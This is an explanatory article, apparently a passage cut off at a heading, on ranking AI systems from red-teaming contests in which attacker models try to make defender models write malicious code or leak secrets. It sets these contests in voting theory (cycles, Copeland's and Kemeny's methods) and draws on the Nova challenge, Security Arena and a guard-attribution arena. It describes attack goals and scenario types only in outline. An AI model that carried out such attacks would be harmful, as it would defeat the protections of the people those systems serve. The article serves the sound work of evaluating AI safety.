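# Ranking AI systems from head-to-head safety contests when the results contain cycles: Copeland's and Kemeny's methods

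## What is a head-to-head safety contest, and how can its results form a cycle?

In a head-to-head safety contest, one AI system, the attacker, tries to cause a safety failure in another, the defender, for instance by getting it to write malicious code or reveal a password. The defender tries to avoid the failure. Organisers run many such contests, record who won each, and use the results to rank the systems from best to worst.

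In head-to-head contests, system A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A chain of wins that returns to its start is a cycle, and any ranking of these three systems contradicts at least one of the results. The same problem arises in elections with three or more candidates, and voting theorists have studied it for more than two centuries. Two of their methods are natural candidates for safety contests. Copeland's method ranks systems by how many opponents each one beats. Kemeny's method picks the order that contradicts the least head-to-head evidence in total. Both methods accept results that contain cycles, but it is less obvious when they produce a single order and when someone still has to break a tie alphabetically or by lot. This affects what an organiser can honestly publish.

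### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Deliberate attack of this kind is called red-teaming, after the military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term for any adversarial probing of a generative AI system for behaviour its makers do not want. They note that red-teaming used to yield mostly qualitative findings, a list of weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them, but now often yields a number, the attack success rate. For one attacker and one defender, this is the share of their contests that end in a safety failure. If they hold 200 conversations and 30 end in a failure, the attack success rate is 15% and the defence success rate is 85%.

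An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the defender, so a rate of 15% may mean a strong defender or a weak attacker. It also depends on the conditions of the contest. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran 945 contests in which the attacker had up to fifteen attempts and could learn from each reply. The three defenders failed in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests when every attempt counted, and in 0%, 0% and 1% of the same contests when only the first attempt counted.

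Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing one attack success rate with another. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. In a medical trial, for example, nobody would call a new treatment superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of what it is meant to measure, which depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. A head-to-head contest largely meets the first condition, since every defender faces the same attackers under the same rules, but it does not in itself help to meet the second.

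### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

One example is the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which ten university teams competed (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025). Five teams built defenders, coding assistants that had to stay useful to programmers without producing insecure code or helping with cyberattacks. All five started from the same language model, which Amazon had trained for the purpose. The other five built attackers, bots that posed as users and held conversations with the assistants.

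Amazon held three scored events before the finals. In each event, every attacker met every defender, for a total of 25 match-ups. Each match-up consisted of 200 conversations of at most five prompts and five replies, so an event produced 5,000 conversations, 1,000 per defender. From the second event on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations per match-up to probe for weaknesses. The organisers shuffled the systems' identities each time so that no team knew which opponent it was facing.

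Labelling a conversation took up to two steps. Amazon's CodeGuru, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw without running it, first checked any Python code the defender had written. If it found a flaw of medium severity or worse, the conversation counted as a successful attack. If the scan found nothing, three cybersecurity experts read the conversation and decided by majority whether the defender had gone along with a malicious request. To keep the experts' task manageable, the organisers told them to judge the intent behind the request and not test the answer, so the attacker won if the defender replied to a malicious request with any code. The attacker got no extra credit for a second failure in the same conversation.

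The organisers then scored each attacker by its average result against the five defenders, and each defender by its average result against the five attackers. Raw averages would have encouraged two low-effort strategies, so the organisers corrected for both.

An attacker could find one attack that works and repeat it 200 times. To discourage this, Sahai and colleagues multiplied the attack success rate in each match-up by a diversity score between 0 and 100%, computed from how much wording the successful conversations shared. In the third event, this correction reversed the order of two attackers against the same defender. The attacker that finished second overall succeeded in 19% of conversations and the one that finished third succeeded in 16%, but their diversity scores were about 60% and 93%, so their adjusted scores were 11.4 and 14.9.

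A defender, for its part, could refuse everything. The organisers therefore measured each defender's usefulness on harmless programming tasks and questions, as a percentage of what the unmodified base model achieved and with a cap at 100. The final score was

defence score = average defence success rate × (utility / 100)⁴.

The fourth power makes this penalty harsh. A defender that keeps 90% of its usefulness keeps only about 66% of its score. In the first event, one team had the second-best defence success rate, 87.1%, but its utility of 74.7 reduced its score to 27.1, and it finished fourth of five.

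The attackers and the defenders had separate rankings. Sahai and colleagues explain that an attacking team's true competitors are the other attacking teams, even though it never meets them. Attackers succeeded in roughly 27% to 33% of conversations in each event, so a joint table of conversations won would have placed most defenders above most attackers only because attacking was harder under these rules. The two final scores are also on different scales, because one is corrected for diversity and the other for utility.

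At the finals, four attackers and four defenders played one more round of match-ups. Eight expert judges then attacked the defenders by hand and reviewed a sample of the automated attacks. With the leaderboard in front of them, they chose the winners by discussion rather than by formula, which is one way to decide a contest when the match results don't settle it. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and a team from Purdue University among the attackers.

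### Two ways to compare systems head to head

The data from such a contest can be used to compare systems two at a time, as well as to calculate averages. There are two ways to make these comparisons, and they can give different results.

In the direct way every system plays both roles, and the two members of a pair meet, each attacking the other. Security Arena, the benchmark of Jain and colleagues, has this form. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and each defended, with 105 contests for every combination of attacker and defender, spread over 21 scenarios. Opus succeeded in 16 of its 105 attacks on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 in 3 of its 105 attacks on Opus. If a successful attack is a win for the attacker and a failed one a win for the defender, Opus won 16 + 102 = 118 of the pair's 210 contests, or 56%. Doing the same for the other pairs gives a pairwise matrix, a table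 that states for every two systems how often the first beat the second:

| Share of contests won by | against Opus 4.6 | against GPT-5.4 | against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | – | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 50% | – |

The margin of a result is the winner's percentage of the pair's contests minus the loser's, here about 12 points for Opus over GPT-5.4 and 14 for Opus over Gemini. When both sides attack equally often, the margin is the difference between their attack success rates. Opus is a Condorcet winner, a system that beats every other one head to head. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each broke the other 7 times in 105, so they are tied. The results contain no cycle and form a weak order, a ranking that allows ties, unlike a strict order. If the last pair had not tied, the matrix would also have reduced to a tournament, a record of who beat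 whom in which every pair has played and no pair is tied.

The indirect way compares two defenders by their results against each attacker, so the two never have to meet. Each attacker casts one vote, for the defender it broke less often, and the defender with more votes wins the pair. The Nova challenge allows only this way because its defenders did not attack. It works equally well for comparing attackers, with the defenders as the voters.

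On the Security Arena figures, the indirect way changes the result for one pair, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which are no longer tied. Attacks by Opus succeeded 16 times against GPT-5.4 and 22 times against Gemini, and attacks by Gemini succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.4 and 24 times against another copy of Gemini. Both sets of results count as votes for GPT-5.4. Attacks by GPT-5.4 succeeded 7 times against each model, so they favor neither. The order is now Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini.

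The two comparisons measure different things. A direct win mixes skill at attacking with skill at defending, and a system can earn it almost entirely by attacking. Opus failed as a defender 25 times in 315 contests and GPT-5.4 failed 30 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. But Opus succeeded 53 times as an attacker, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 17 times. Opus's clear direct win over GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence of which is safer to deploy. The indirect comparison of defenders seems better for that question, provided that the attackers resemble those the system will meet in use. Jain and colleagues warn against reading small differences in their matrix as a general ranking of models.

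The second edition of the Nova challenge, planned for 2026, moved partway towards direct contests. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) kept the format of five teams against five, but Amazon's published rules also require the teams that build coding assistants to build bots that imitate malicious users. Amazon runs these bots against rival teams' assistants, so these teams attack each other's systems. The rules still call for separate rankings of the two sides.

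### Three defenders in a circle

It takes only three defenders and three attackers to produce a cycle. Suppose that attackers X, Y and Z break defenders A, B and C at these rates:

| Attack success rate | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Attacker Y | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker Z | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Attacker X breaks defender A less often than B (10% of contests versus 20%), and so does Y (20% versus 30%). Only Z breaks A more often, so A beats B by two attackers to one. X and Z both break B less often than C, so B beats C by two to one. Although A beats B and B beats C, C beats A by two to one, because Y breaks C in 10% of contests and A in 20%, and Z breaks C in 20% and A in 30%. In the pairwise matrix, each of these results is a win by two thirds to one third, a margin of 33 percentage points.

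Each attacker has a consistent order of the defenders from hardest to easiest: A, B, C for X; C, A, B for Y; and B, C, A for Z. The cycle appears only when we add up their votes for each pair, so it is not a sign of bad data. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in a 1785 essay on majority decisions that a group of voters, each with a sensible ranking of the candidates, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority. Political scientists call this Condorcet's paradox.

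Direct contests can form the same kind of cycle. Suppose A succeeds in 30% of its attacks on B, B in 30% of its attacks on C, and C in 30% of its attacks on A, while attacks in the opposite direction succeed 10% of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%.

What has to be true of the systems for this to happen? Suppose that it were not possible for an attacker to suit one defender better than another. The success rate of system i against system j would then be just the sum of two numbers, i's strength in attack, s(i), and j's weakness in defence, w(j). The margin of i over j in a direct contest would be

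[s(i) + w(j)] − [s(j) + w(i)] = [s(i) − w(i)] − [s(j) − w(j)].

Each system has a single number, its strength minus its weakness, and the system with the higher number wins. Numbers can be put in order, so no cycle can occur. The indirect way cannot produce a cycle under this assumption either, because the defenders rank in the same order of difficulty for every attacker and the votes are unanimous. A cycle therefore requires some attackers to do better or worse against particular defenders than the attackers' overall strength and the defenders' overall weakness would suggest. In the three-attacker table, every defender fails 20% of the time on average and every attacker succeeds 20% of the time on average, so all the variation comes from which attacker faces which defender.

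AI systems do show this kind of fit. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender and scenario, Jain and colleagues found that Opus gave away a secret from an earlier session in 30 contests and Gemini in 3. In a scenario built on a false claim of authority, Gemini failed in 26 contests and Opus in none. An attacker that specialises in the first kind of failure would count as a vote for Gemini as the safer system, and one that specialises in the second would count as a vote for Opus. Two defenders can't form a cycle, but disagreement like this can produce one among three or more if the attackers vary enough.

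### Averages do not cycle, but they depend on the field

All three defenders in the table above average 20%, and these averages don't show the cycle. Averages can never form a cycle, because each system gets a single number. If A's average is lower than B's and B's is lower than C's, then A's is lower than C's. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, also give each system one number, so they can't show a cycle either. An organiser who wants a simple ranked list may use only the averages, as the Nova challenge did.

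However, an average depends on which attackers took part. Without attacker Z, A leads with an average failure rate of 15%, ahead of C with 20% and B with 25%. Without X, C leads with 15%, and without Y, B leads with 15%. Each defender comes first in one of the three cases, although none of the defenders has changed. Adding an attacker can also change the result. If the team behind attacker X enters a second, nearly identical bot, A's average falls to 17.5%, B's stays at 20% and C's rises to 22.5%.

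Head-to-head comparisons only partly avoid this problem. In direct contests, the result between A and B comes from their own meetings, so the presence of C cannot change it, though it can change an average over all opponents. In indirect comparisons, each attacker counts as one vote between two defenders, so adding or removing attackers can change the votes as well as the averages. The vote ignores the size of the difference, so an attacker that breaks one defender far more often than the other counts the same as one that finds a difference of half a percentage point. This can be seen as a weakness, since large differences are usually more informative, or as a strength, since a single extreme attacker cannot decide the ranking alone.

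The Nova results show the effect in real data. Sahai and colleagues published the attack success rates of all 25 match-ups for each of the three scored events, though not for the finals. For the two defenders that led the third event, the rates were these:

| Third event, attack success rate | Top-ranked defender | Second-ranked defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 44.5% | 65.5% |
| Attacker 2 | 15.5% | 18.0% |
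| Attacker 3 | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Attacker 4 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Attacker 5 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The top-ranked defender has the better average, but three of the five attackers had less success against the other one. Without Attacker 1, by far the strongest, the averages would be 7.1% and 5.0%, and the two defenders would swap places. Similarly, in the second event, the fourth-placed defender beat the third-placed one by three attackers to two despite a slightly worse average.

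Neither reversal is a cycle, and the published rates contain no cycles. Comparing the defenders in pairs, attacker by attacker, gives a consistent order in each of the three events, as does comparing the attackers in pairs, defender by defender. In the third event, ranking the defenders by head-to-head wins gives the official order with the first two places swapped. These results are only somewhat reassuring, because five systems on each side leave few opportunities for a cycle, several pairs were decided by three votes to two, and some single votes were decided by one conversation in 200. Whether larger contests between AI systems produce cycles is a separate empirical question.

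### What counts as a win

All of this assumes that somebody has decided which contests each side won. That decision can change the pairwise matrix before anyone applies a ranking method.

In the third Nova event, for example, one defender's rank in raw defence success depended on how the organisers counted failed conversations. The defender in third place gave way to attackers in 131 of its 1,000 conversations. The results list another 119 as "failures", presumably technical breakdowns. The published defence success rate of 75%, the third highest, matches these figures only if the failures count as successful attacks. That rule is defensible, because an assistant that does not answer is no use to anybody. But if the organisers had counted the 119 conversations as successful defences, the rate would have been 86.9%, the highest of the five. If they had left them out, it would have been 85.1%,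 in second place just behind the leader's 85.4%.

The judge's criterion can have a similar effect. In Security Arena, the main criterion for many scenarios checks particular parts of the defender's answer for forbidden content. Jain and colleagues also tried a broader criterion, which checks the whole output and counts a protected item even if the defender repeats it while refusing. Opus is the best defender under the main criterion, with 25 failures in 315 contests to GPT-5.4's 30, but under the broader one it has 48 to GPT-5.4's 34. In some of the additional failures, the defender repeated something the attacker had supplied, so there is room to argue about which criterion is right, and a ranking method can't settle that.

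A subtler difficulty is working out which system deserves credit for a defence. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, built an arena in which an attacker and a defender compete over a third system, the target, which is the language model being protected. The defender is a guard that can block an incoming message, rewrite it, or edit the target's reply before anyone sees it. They planted invented secrets in the target so that they could tell a real leak from a plausible fabrication. The obvious measure of success is the defence rate, the share of rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing.

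In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal guard achieved a defence rate of 100% without blocking a single message, because the target model refused all thirty attacks unaided. A second run with a different target model gave the same result. Shen and colleagues therefore record what ended each round: the guard blocked the message, the guard altered the reply, the target refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. From this they compute an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the guard itself stopped. The minimal guard's attributed rate was 0%. An independently written guard that blocked every attack in a run of six rounds had 100% for both rates.

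These two guards tie on the defence rate, and the second wins by the widest possible margin on the attributed rate. The defence rate may well be the right measure for a buyer who will use the guard with that same target model and cares only about whether secrets get out. But it is worthless for comparing guards, and it would mislead anyone who meant to use the minimal guard with a weaker model. Shen and colleagues report that, with one target, the attacker never got past a minimal guard running on a small model, but with another target it succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds. A more elaborate guard, with three stages of checking and the same small model, let nothing through with either target, so the two guards tied with the first target and were 70 percentage points apart with the second.

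A blocked attack normally leaves no evidence of how dangerous it was, so the arena also tests the messages that guards block. The software still passes a blocked message to the target and scores the reply, but delivers the reply to nobody. The arena can then credit an attacker for a strong attack that a good guard stopped, and credit the guard for the harm it prevented. This second score could also separate two attackers that tied on attack success rate because both failed in every round against the same guard.

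## When can results with cycles be ranked without an arbitrary choice?

Once the organisers have settled who won each contest, they need a rule that turns the pairwise matrix of results into a ranking. Whether the rule gives a well-defined order when the results contain a cycle depends on what "well defined" means. The term can mean at least five things, and a rule may satisfy one meaning but not another.

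In the weakest sense, results can be ranked if the rule always returns something. Copeland's method does because wins can always be counted, and Kemeny's does because, among a finite number of orders, at least one must contradict the least evidence. A stronger requirement is that the rule return one strict order, without ties or a list of equally good alternatives. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically meets this requirement, but only by making an arbitrary choice. Organisers will therefore usually also want the rule to be neutral, meaning that it treats systems alike whatever their names or positions in the list. If they swap the labels of two systems and apply the rule again, those two should swap places in the ranking and nothing else should change.

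The other two meanings concern whether the order changes when the data change slightly, such as when a few contests go the other way, or when one system enters or withdraws and the rest stay as they were.

For a given rule and matrix, we can determine mathematically whether the rule returns a result, whether that result is a single strict order, and whether the rule produces it neutrally. How well the order withstands small changes depends on how close the results were, and how well it withstands a new entrant depends on who enters. A mathematically sound ranking can therefore still be worth little if a few more contests would have changed it.

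### Symmetry rules out a neutral strict order

Suppose system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%. If we relabel A as B, B as C and C as A, then A's win over B becomes B's win over C by the same score, which is already in the matrix. The same holds for the other two wins, so the matrix doesn't change.

Mathematicians call such a relabelling an automorphism. Keeping every label the same is a trivial automorphism, and *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) calls a tournament with no other automorphism "rigid". Below, a symmetry is a relabelling that moves at least one system and leaves the matrix unchanged.

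If a matrix has a symmetry, no neutral rule can return a single strict order for it. The proof is short. Let M be the matrix, σ the relabelling and f(M) the order that the rule returns. Neutrality means that relabelling the input relabels the output in the same way:

f(σM) = σf(M).

Since σ is a symmetry, σM = M, and therefore

f(M) = σf(M).

So the relabelling also leaves the order unchanged. The system in first place must therefore keep its label, and so must every system below it. This contradicts the assumption that the relabelling moves at least one system.

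Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version of this result that covers chess tournaments, football leagues and elections (Feys calls the property anonymity rather than neutrality). Organisers therefore cannot break the tie between A, B and C by adding more neutral criteria computed from the matrix, since each one will give all three the same value. Nokhrin and Patrakeev (2025), in *Axiomatic and Erdős–Moon approaches to tournament rankings*, likewise state that the three-player cycle has no fair ranking without ties under virtually every known set of fairness conditions.

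Results can be symmetric without containing a cycle. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) uses the smallest possible case, in which two voters disagree about two candidates. In a safety contest, the voters could be two attackers and the candidates two defenders, with each attacker breaking a different defender less often. Swapping the defenders' names gives the same pair of votes, so the votes favour neither defender. This is an ordinary tie, and three systems in a cycle with equal margins are tied in the same way.

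Feys lists the organisers' options: they can accept the tie, favour some systems by name, draw lots, or bring in further information. For example, if the matrix records only how often each defender failed, the severity of the failures might break the tie on grounds that matter to a buyer.

### Without symmetry, a neutral rule exists

The converse also holds. If no relabelling leaves the matrix unchanged, some neutral rule returns a strict order for it. Xia (2024), in *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules*, proves this for elections, where the input is a set of ballots, by a construction called canonical labelling. The idea carries over to a pairwise matrix:

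1. Write out the matrix once for every order in which it is possible to list the systems. Four systems give 24 tables.
2. Check that no two tables are the same. They cannot be, because the relabelling that turned one listing into the other would then be a symmetry.
3. Pick one table by a fixed criterion that uses only the numbers. For example, read the tables row by row and, at the first place where two of them differ, prefer the one with the larger number.
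4. Return the systems in the order in which the chosen table lists them.

The choice doesn't depend on the systems' names, so the rule is neutral. Trying every listing becomes slow as the number of systems grows (ten systems give 3.6 million tables), and much of Xia's paper is about faster methods.

Xia shows that, in elections, a single rule can be neutral for every set of ballots except those whose symmetry forces an arbitrary choice. The construction above gives such a rule for matrices, so an organiser does not have to choose between one rule that is neutral for some results and another that is neutral for others.

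A neutral rule can still produce a bad order. Step 3 would be just as neutral if it preferred the smaller number, and the rule would then tend to put the heaviest losers first. Neutrality only excludes favouritism. To decide how to weigh the evidence, organisers need a rule with a better rationale, such as Copeland's or Kemeny's, though such a rule may leave ties that a neutral rule could have broken.

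### How often a cycle comes with a symmetry

Four systems play six pairings. If only the winner of each pairing counts and none of them ends in a tie, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tournaments. Sorting them by how many opponents each system beats gives four types:

| Wins of the four systems | Number of tournaments | Cycle | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | no | no |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | yes | yes |
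| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | yes | no |

The 24 tournaments without a cycle correspond to the 24 ways of ordering four systems. In the next two types, three systems form a cycle and the fourth either beats them all or loses to them all. Any of the four systems can be the one outside the cycle, and the cycle can run in either direction, so there are eight tournaments of each type. These 16 tournaments have a symmetry because rotating the three systems in the cycle leaves all the results the same.

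The last type has cycles but no symmetry. A symmetry would have to send each system to one with the same number of wins, so it could only swap the two systems with two wins, the two with one win, or both pairs. But one system in each pair beat the other, and a swap would reverse that result, so every system has to stay where it is.

With four systems, 40 of the 64 possible tournaments contain a cycle, but a neutral rule can still return a strict order in 24 of those 40. A cycle therefore does not always require arbitrary tie-breaking. With three systems, a cycle does require it if the rule considers only who won each contest, because both cyclic tournaments are symmetric. With five systems, 184 of the 1,024 possible tournaments (18%) have a symmetry, compared with 25% for three or four. These shares treat every result as a coin toss, so they do not predict how often symmetry occurs in real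 contests.

Even the 16 symmetric tournaments determine part of the ranking. If one system beats the other three, it is a Condorcet winner, and only the places below it are in doubt. Feys works through the opposite case, in which three teams in a cycle all beat a fourth. The fourth team is clearly last, but the other three can be ordered in six ways, and the results give no reason to prefer any of them.

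The count also ignores the size of the wins. If a rule uses the percentages, a symmetry requires them to match exactly. Suppose that three systems beat each other in a circle, each with a true probability of 60%, and that each pair meets 200 times. The winners of the three pairings will have exactly the same number of wins only about once in 500 tries. Exact symmetry is therefore mainly a problem for rules that discard the percentages, as Copeland's does. In the Security Arena results in the previous section, for example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini are interchangeable on wins and ties alone, since both lost to Opus and they tied with each other. The percentages separate them, but only by about one point in their results against Opus.

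### A four-system example

The later sections use one example with cycles and no symmetry. It comes from Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, who devised it to show that two reasonable ways of ranking can disagree. Their version describes each result by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, and even the closest result in it is a win by 88%. Dividing all the log-odds by ten keeps the pattern and gives less lopsided percentages:

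| Share of contests won by | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 82% | 8% | 69% |
| B | 18% | – | 62% | 55% |
| C | 92% | 38% | – | 35% |
| D | 31% | 45% | 65% | – |

A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats only A, and D beats only C. The numbers of wins are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the tournament belongs to the last type in the count and has no symmetry, even if the percentages are ignored.

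The results contain three cycles. In the first, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the second, A beats D, D beats C and C beats A. The third includes all four systems, with A beating B, B beating D, D beating C and C beating A. All three depend on C's win over A. If A had won that pairing, the order A, B, D, C would agree with every result. But C's win over A has the largest margin in the matrix, 84 percentage points, so it would be odd to dismiss it as a fluke.

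The numbers are invented, and some are extreme for a safety contest. If both systems attack equally often, a margin of 84 points means that at least 84% of C's attacks on A succeed. The largest margin in Security Arena was about 14 points.

### Small changes in the data

No neutral rule can return strict orders that stay the same under every small change in the results. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40% and the rule puts A first. If A's share falls gradually to 40%, the matrix becomes the original with the labels swapped, so the rule must put B first. The order flips at some point during that shift, and near that point a single contest can decide which system comes first. Organisers can check how far their own matrix is from such a point.

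A cycle with nearly equal margins is almost symmetric. Suppose that, in 200 contests per pair, A beats B 122 times, B beats C 120 times and C beats A 118 times. These results have no exact symmetry, so a neutral rule can return a strict order. A sensible one is A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest win. But if three of B's wins over C had gone the other way, B would have beaten C only 117 times. That would be the narrowest win, and the same reasoning would give C, A, B. Changing three of the 600 contests would therefore move C from last place to first. Near-symmetry like this is probably a more common difficulty in measured data than the exact symmetry in the proof.

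Liu and colleagues work out how much change an order can withstand under a close relative of Kemeny's method that weights each result by its log-odds. The best order stays best as long as the changes in log-odds, summed over all pairs, total less than its lead over the runner-up. They give a simple formula for the lead when the matrix has a certain structure, as it does in the four-system example. The lead there is 0.2, the log-odds of B's 55% win over D. If that pairing had ended 50–50, the best order would tie with another that differs only in swapping B and D. Some places in the order are therefore fairly secure and others are not, and a single verdict on the whole order would not show this difference.

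### Adding or removing a system

A ranking can also change because the field changes, even if every existing result stays exactly the same. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the classic theorem about this. It concerns procedures that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and it shows that no procedure can meet four conditions at once:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
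- If everybody ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how the individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single individual dictates the result.

In an indirect contest the attackers are the individuals, and independence is the condition that would prevent a new defender from reordering the others.

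Any reasonable rule puts the winner first when only two systems compete, but no such rule can satisfy independence when three systems form a cycle. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Any strict ranking of the three must contradict at least one of these results, for example by placing A above C. If B then withdraws, C moves above A, although the results between them have not changed. Ranking all three as tied also violates independence, because B's withdrawal would again move C above A.

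The four-system example allows a more drastic change. A rule might rank C first because of its 92% win over A. If A then withdrew, C would drop from first place to last, because it lost to both B and D and the only order that agrees with all the remaining results is B, D, C.

Organisers can keep independence by giving up something else. They could rank the defenders by their results against one attacker, which makes that attacker a dictator in Arrow's sense. A better option is to rank defenders by their average attack success rates. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this method because it covers only procedures that work from rankings. If the set of attackers is fixed, a new defender cannot change any other defender's average. This does not work in direct contests, where every new system is also a new attacker.

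A more modest demand is that near-copies of a system should not affect the ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) call this clone consistency in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. They consider it desirable for AI evaluation, where testing variants of the same design can produce near-duplicates. In their comparison of voting rules, neither Copeland's method nor Kemeny's is clone-consistent, though some other rules that always pick a Condorcet winner are. A copy can change a ranking that depends on the number of wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each system has one win. If the team behind B enters a second version with much the same results, A beats it and C loses to it, so A now has two wins and C still has one.

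## What order does Copeland's method give when there is a cycle?

Copeland's method ranks systems by their Copeland scores. The score of system i is

score(i) = (number of opponents i beats) + ½ × (number of opponents i ties with),

and the system with the highest score comes first. Only the outcome of each pairing matters. In Security Arena, for example, Opus 4.6 beat both of its opponents and scores 2, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied with each other, score ½ each.

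The method always returns a ranking, but two systems can have the same score, so the ranking is a weak order. A cycle makes equal scores much more likely.

### Llull and Copeland

The method is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in a seminar at the University of Michigan in 1951. Ramon Llull, a Catalan philosopher and missionary, had described it nearly seven centuries earlier. *Llull's writings on electoral systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) translates three of his texts on church elections. In the oldest, from between 1274 and 1283, each pair of candidates leaves the room in turn while the others vote between the two. The winner of each vote gets one dot, whatever the size of the majority, and the candidate with the most dots takes office. In Llull's novel *Blaquerna* (1283), nuns choose an abbess in much the same way.

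Llull's treatise of 1299, which some accounts cite instead as the origin of the method, describes a different procedure. *A rediscovered Llull tract and the Augsburg Web Edition* (Drton, Hägele and colleagues, 2004) identifies it as successive elimination: two candidates meet, the loser drops out, and the winner meets the next candidate. This takes 15 votes for 16 candidates instead of 120, but Hägele and Pukelsheim warn that it can strongly favour candidates who enter late. In a cycle of three, the last one to enter always wins.

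Llull gave both members of a tied pair a full point, so a system that ties with everyone scores as much as one that beats everyone. Half points avoid this and keep the total number of points the same whatever the results. If two candidates had equally many points, Llull's rule called for a new vote between them and, if that was also tied, for drawing lots, although in 1223 the Church had banned the use of lots in elections.

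### A Condorcet winner always comes first

Among n systems, a Condorcet winner beats all the others and scores n − 1. Every other system loses to the Condorcet winner and scores at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner is alone in first place, even if the systems below it form cycles.

The same argument works for groups. Suppose that each of k systems beats every system outside the group. Each member has at least n − k points, while an outsider can earn points only against other outsiders, so it has at most n − k − 1. Every member therefore ranks above every outsider, whatever the results within the group.

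When no pair is tied, the defenders always divide into blocks, where every member of a higher block beats every member of a lower one and all cycles lie within blocks. Copeland's method always puts the blocks in the right order, so a cycle can only affect the order within its block. For instance, when three defenders in a cycle all beat a fourth, each of the three scores 2 and the fourth scores 0.

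### Without tied pairs, every cycle causes a tie in the ranking

Copeland's method does less well at ordering the systems within a block. If no pair is tied, the Copeland scores are all different if and only if the results contain no cycle.

To see why, suppose first that the n scores are all different. Without tied pairs, each score is a whole number from 0 to n − 1. There are only n such numbers, so each occurs once. The system with n − 1 points beat all the others. Removing it changes no other score, because no system won a point against it. The remaining n − 1 systems have the scores 0 to n − 2, so the next system beat all those that remain, and so on down the list. Each system beat all those below it, so a chain of wins can only lead down the list, and there can be no cycle.

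Conversely, suppose there is no cycle. A path that starts at any system and repeatedly moves to one that beat the current system never visits a system twice, so it must end at a system that no other system beat. Since no pair is tied, that system beat all the others and has n − 1 points. The same argument applied to the remaining systems gives one that lost only to the first, so it has n − 2 points. Repeating this gives scores down to 0, so no two scores are equal.

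A cycle therefore always leaves at least two systems tied, and because the proof also applies to each block separately, these systems are in the same block as the cycle. Of the 64 possible tournaments among four systems, Copeland's method gives a strict order only for the 24 without a cycle. For another 24, a neutral rule could give a strict order, but Copeland's method does not.

The share of tournaments that get a strict order falls quickly as the number of systems grows. It is 6 in 8 for three systems, 120 in 1,024 (12%) for five and about one in ten million for ten. These shares treat every contest as a coin toss, so real systems that differ clearly in strength will produce fewer cycles than they suggest. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, a tournament can produce 4 different score lists for four systems and 167 for eight. In each case only one list has no repeated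 score.

Ties for first place are less of a problem. A single system leads in half of the 64 possible four-system tournaments and in 59% of those with five systems. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (2022) proves that the probability of a single leader approaches 1 as the number of players increases, which Richard Epstein had stated without proof in 1967. A large contest between evenly matched systems would therefore probably have one winner and many ties further down.

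Running more contests usually separates two systems tied on average win rate, but it separates systems with equal Copeland scores only if it changes which system wins a pairing.

### An exception when a pair is tied

The theorem needs every pairing to have a winner. If one is tied, half points can make all the scores different despite a cycle. Five systems are enough:

| System | Beats | Ties with | Loses to | Copeland score |
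|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | – | C | 3 |
| B | C, D | E | A | 2.5 |
| C | A, D | – | B, E | 2 |
| E | C | B | A, D | 1.5 |
| D | E | – | A, B, C | 1 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but Copeland's method gives the strict order A, B, C, E, D without needing a tie-break. This order contradicts C's win over A, E's win over C and D's win over E.

The order is strict only because B and E tied. If B had beaten E, A and B would both have 3 points, and D and E would both have 1. If E had beaten B, then B, C and E would all have 2. Llull's convention, which gives each side a full point for a tie, would also produce equal scores, with A and B on 3 and C and E on 2.

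No smaller example exists. With three systems, a cycle uses every pairing, so none can be tied and each system has one point. With four, suppose that A, B and C form a cycle. Each has one point from it, so all three scores can differ only if one of them beats D, one ties with D and one loses to D. But then D has 1.5 points, the same as the system it tied with. The only other possible cycle runs through all four systems, with the two remaining pairs tied, and gives each system 1.5 points.

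Exact ties are rare in direct contests with hundreds of conversations per pair. They are more common in indirect contests with an even number of attackers, where the votes can split evenly.

### Tie-breaks from sport

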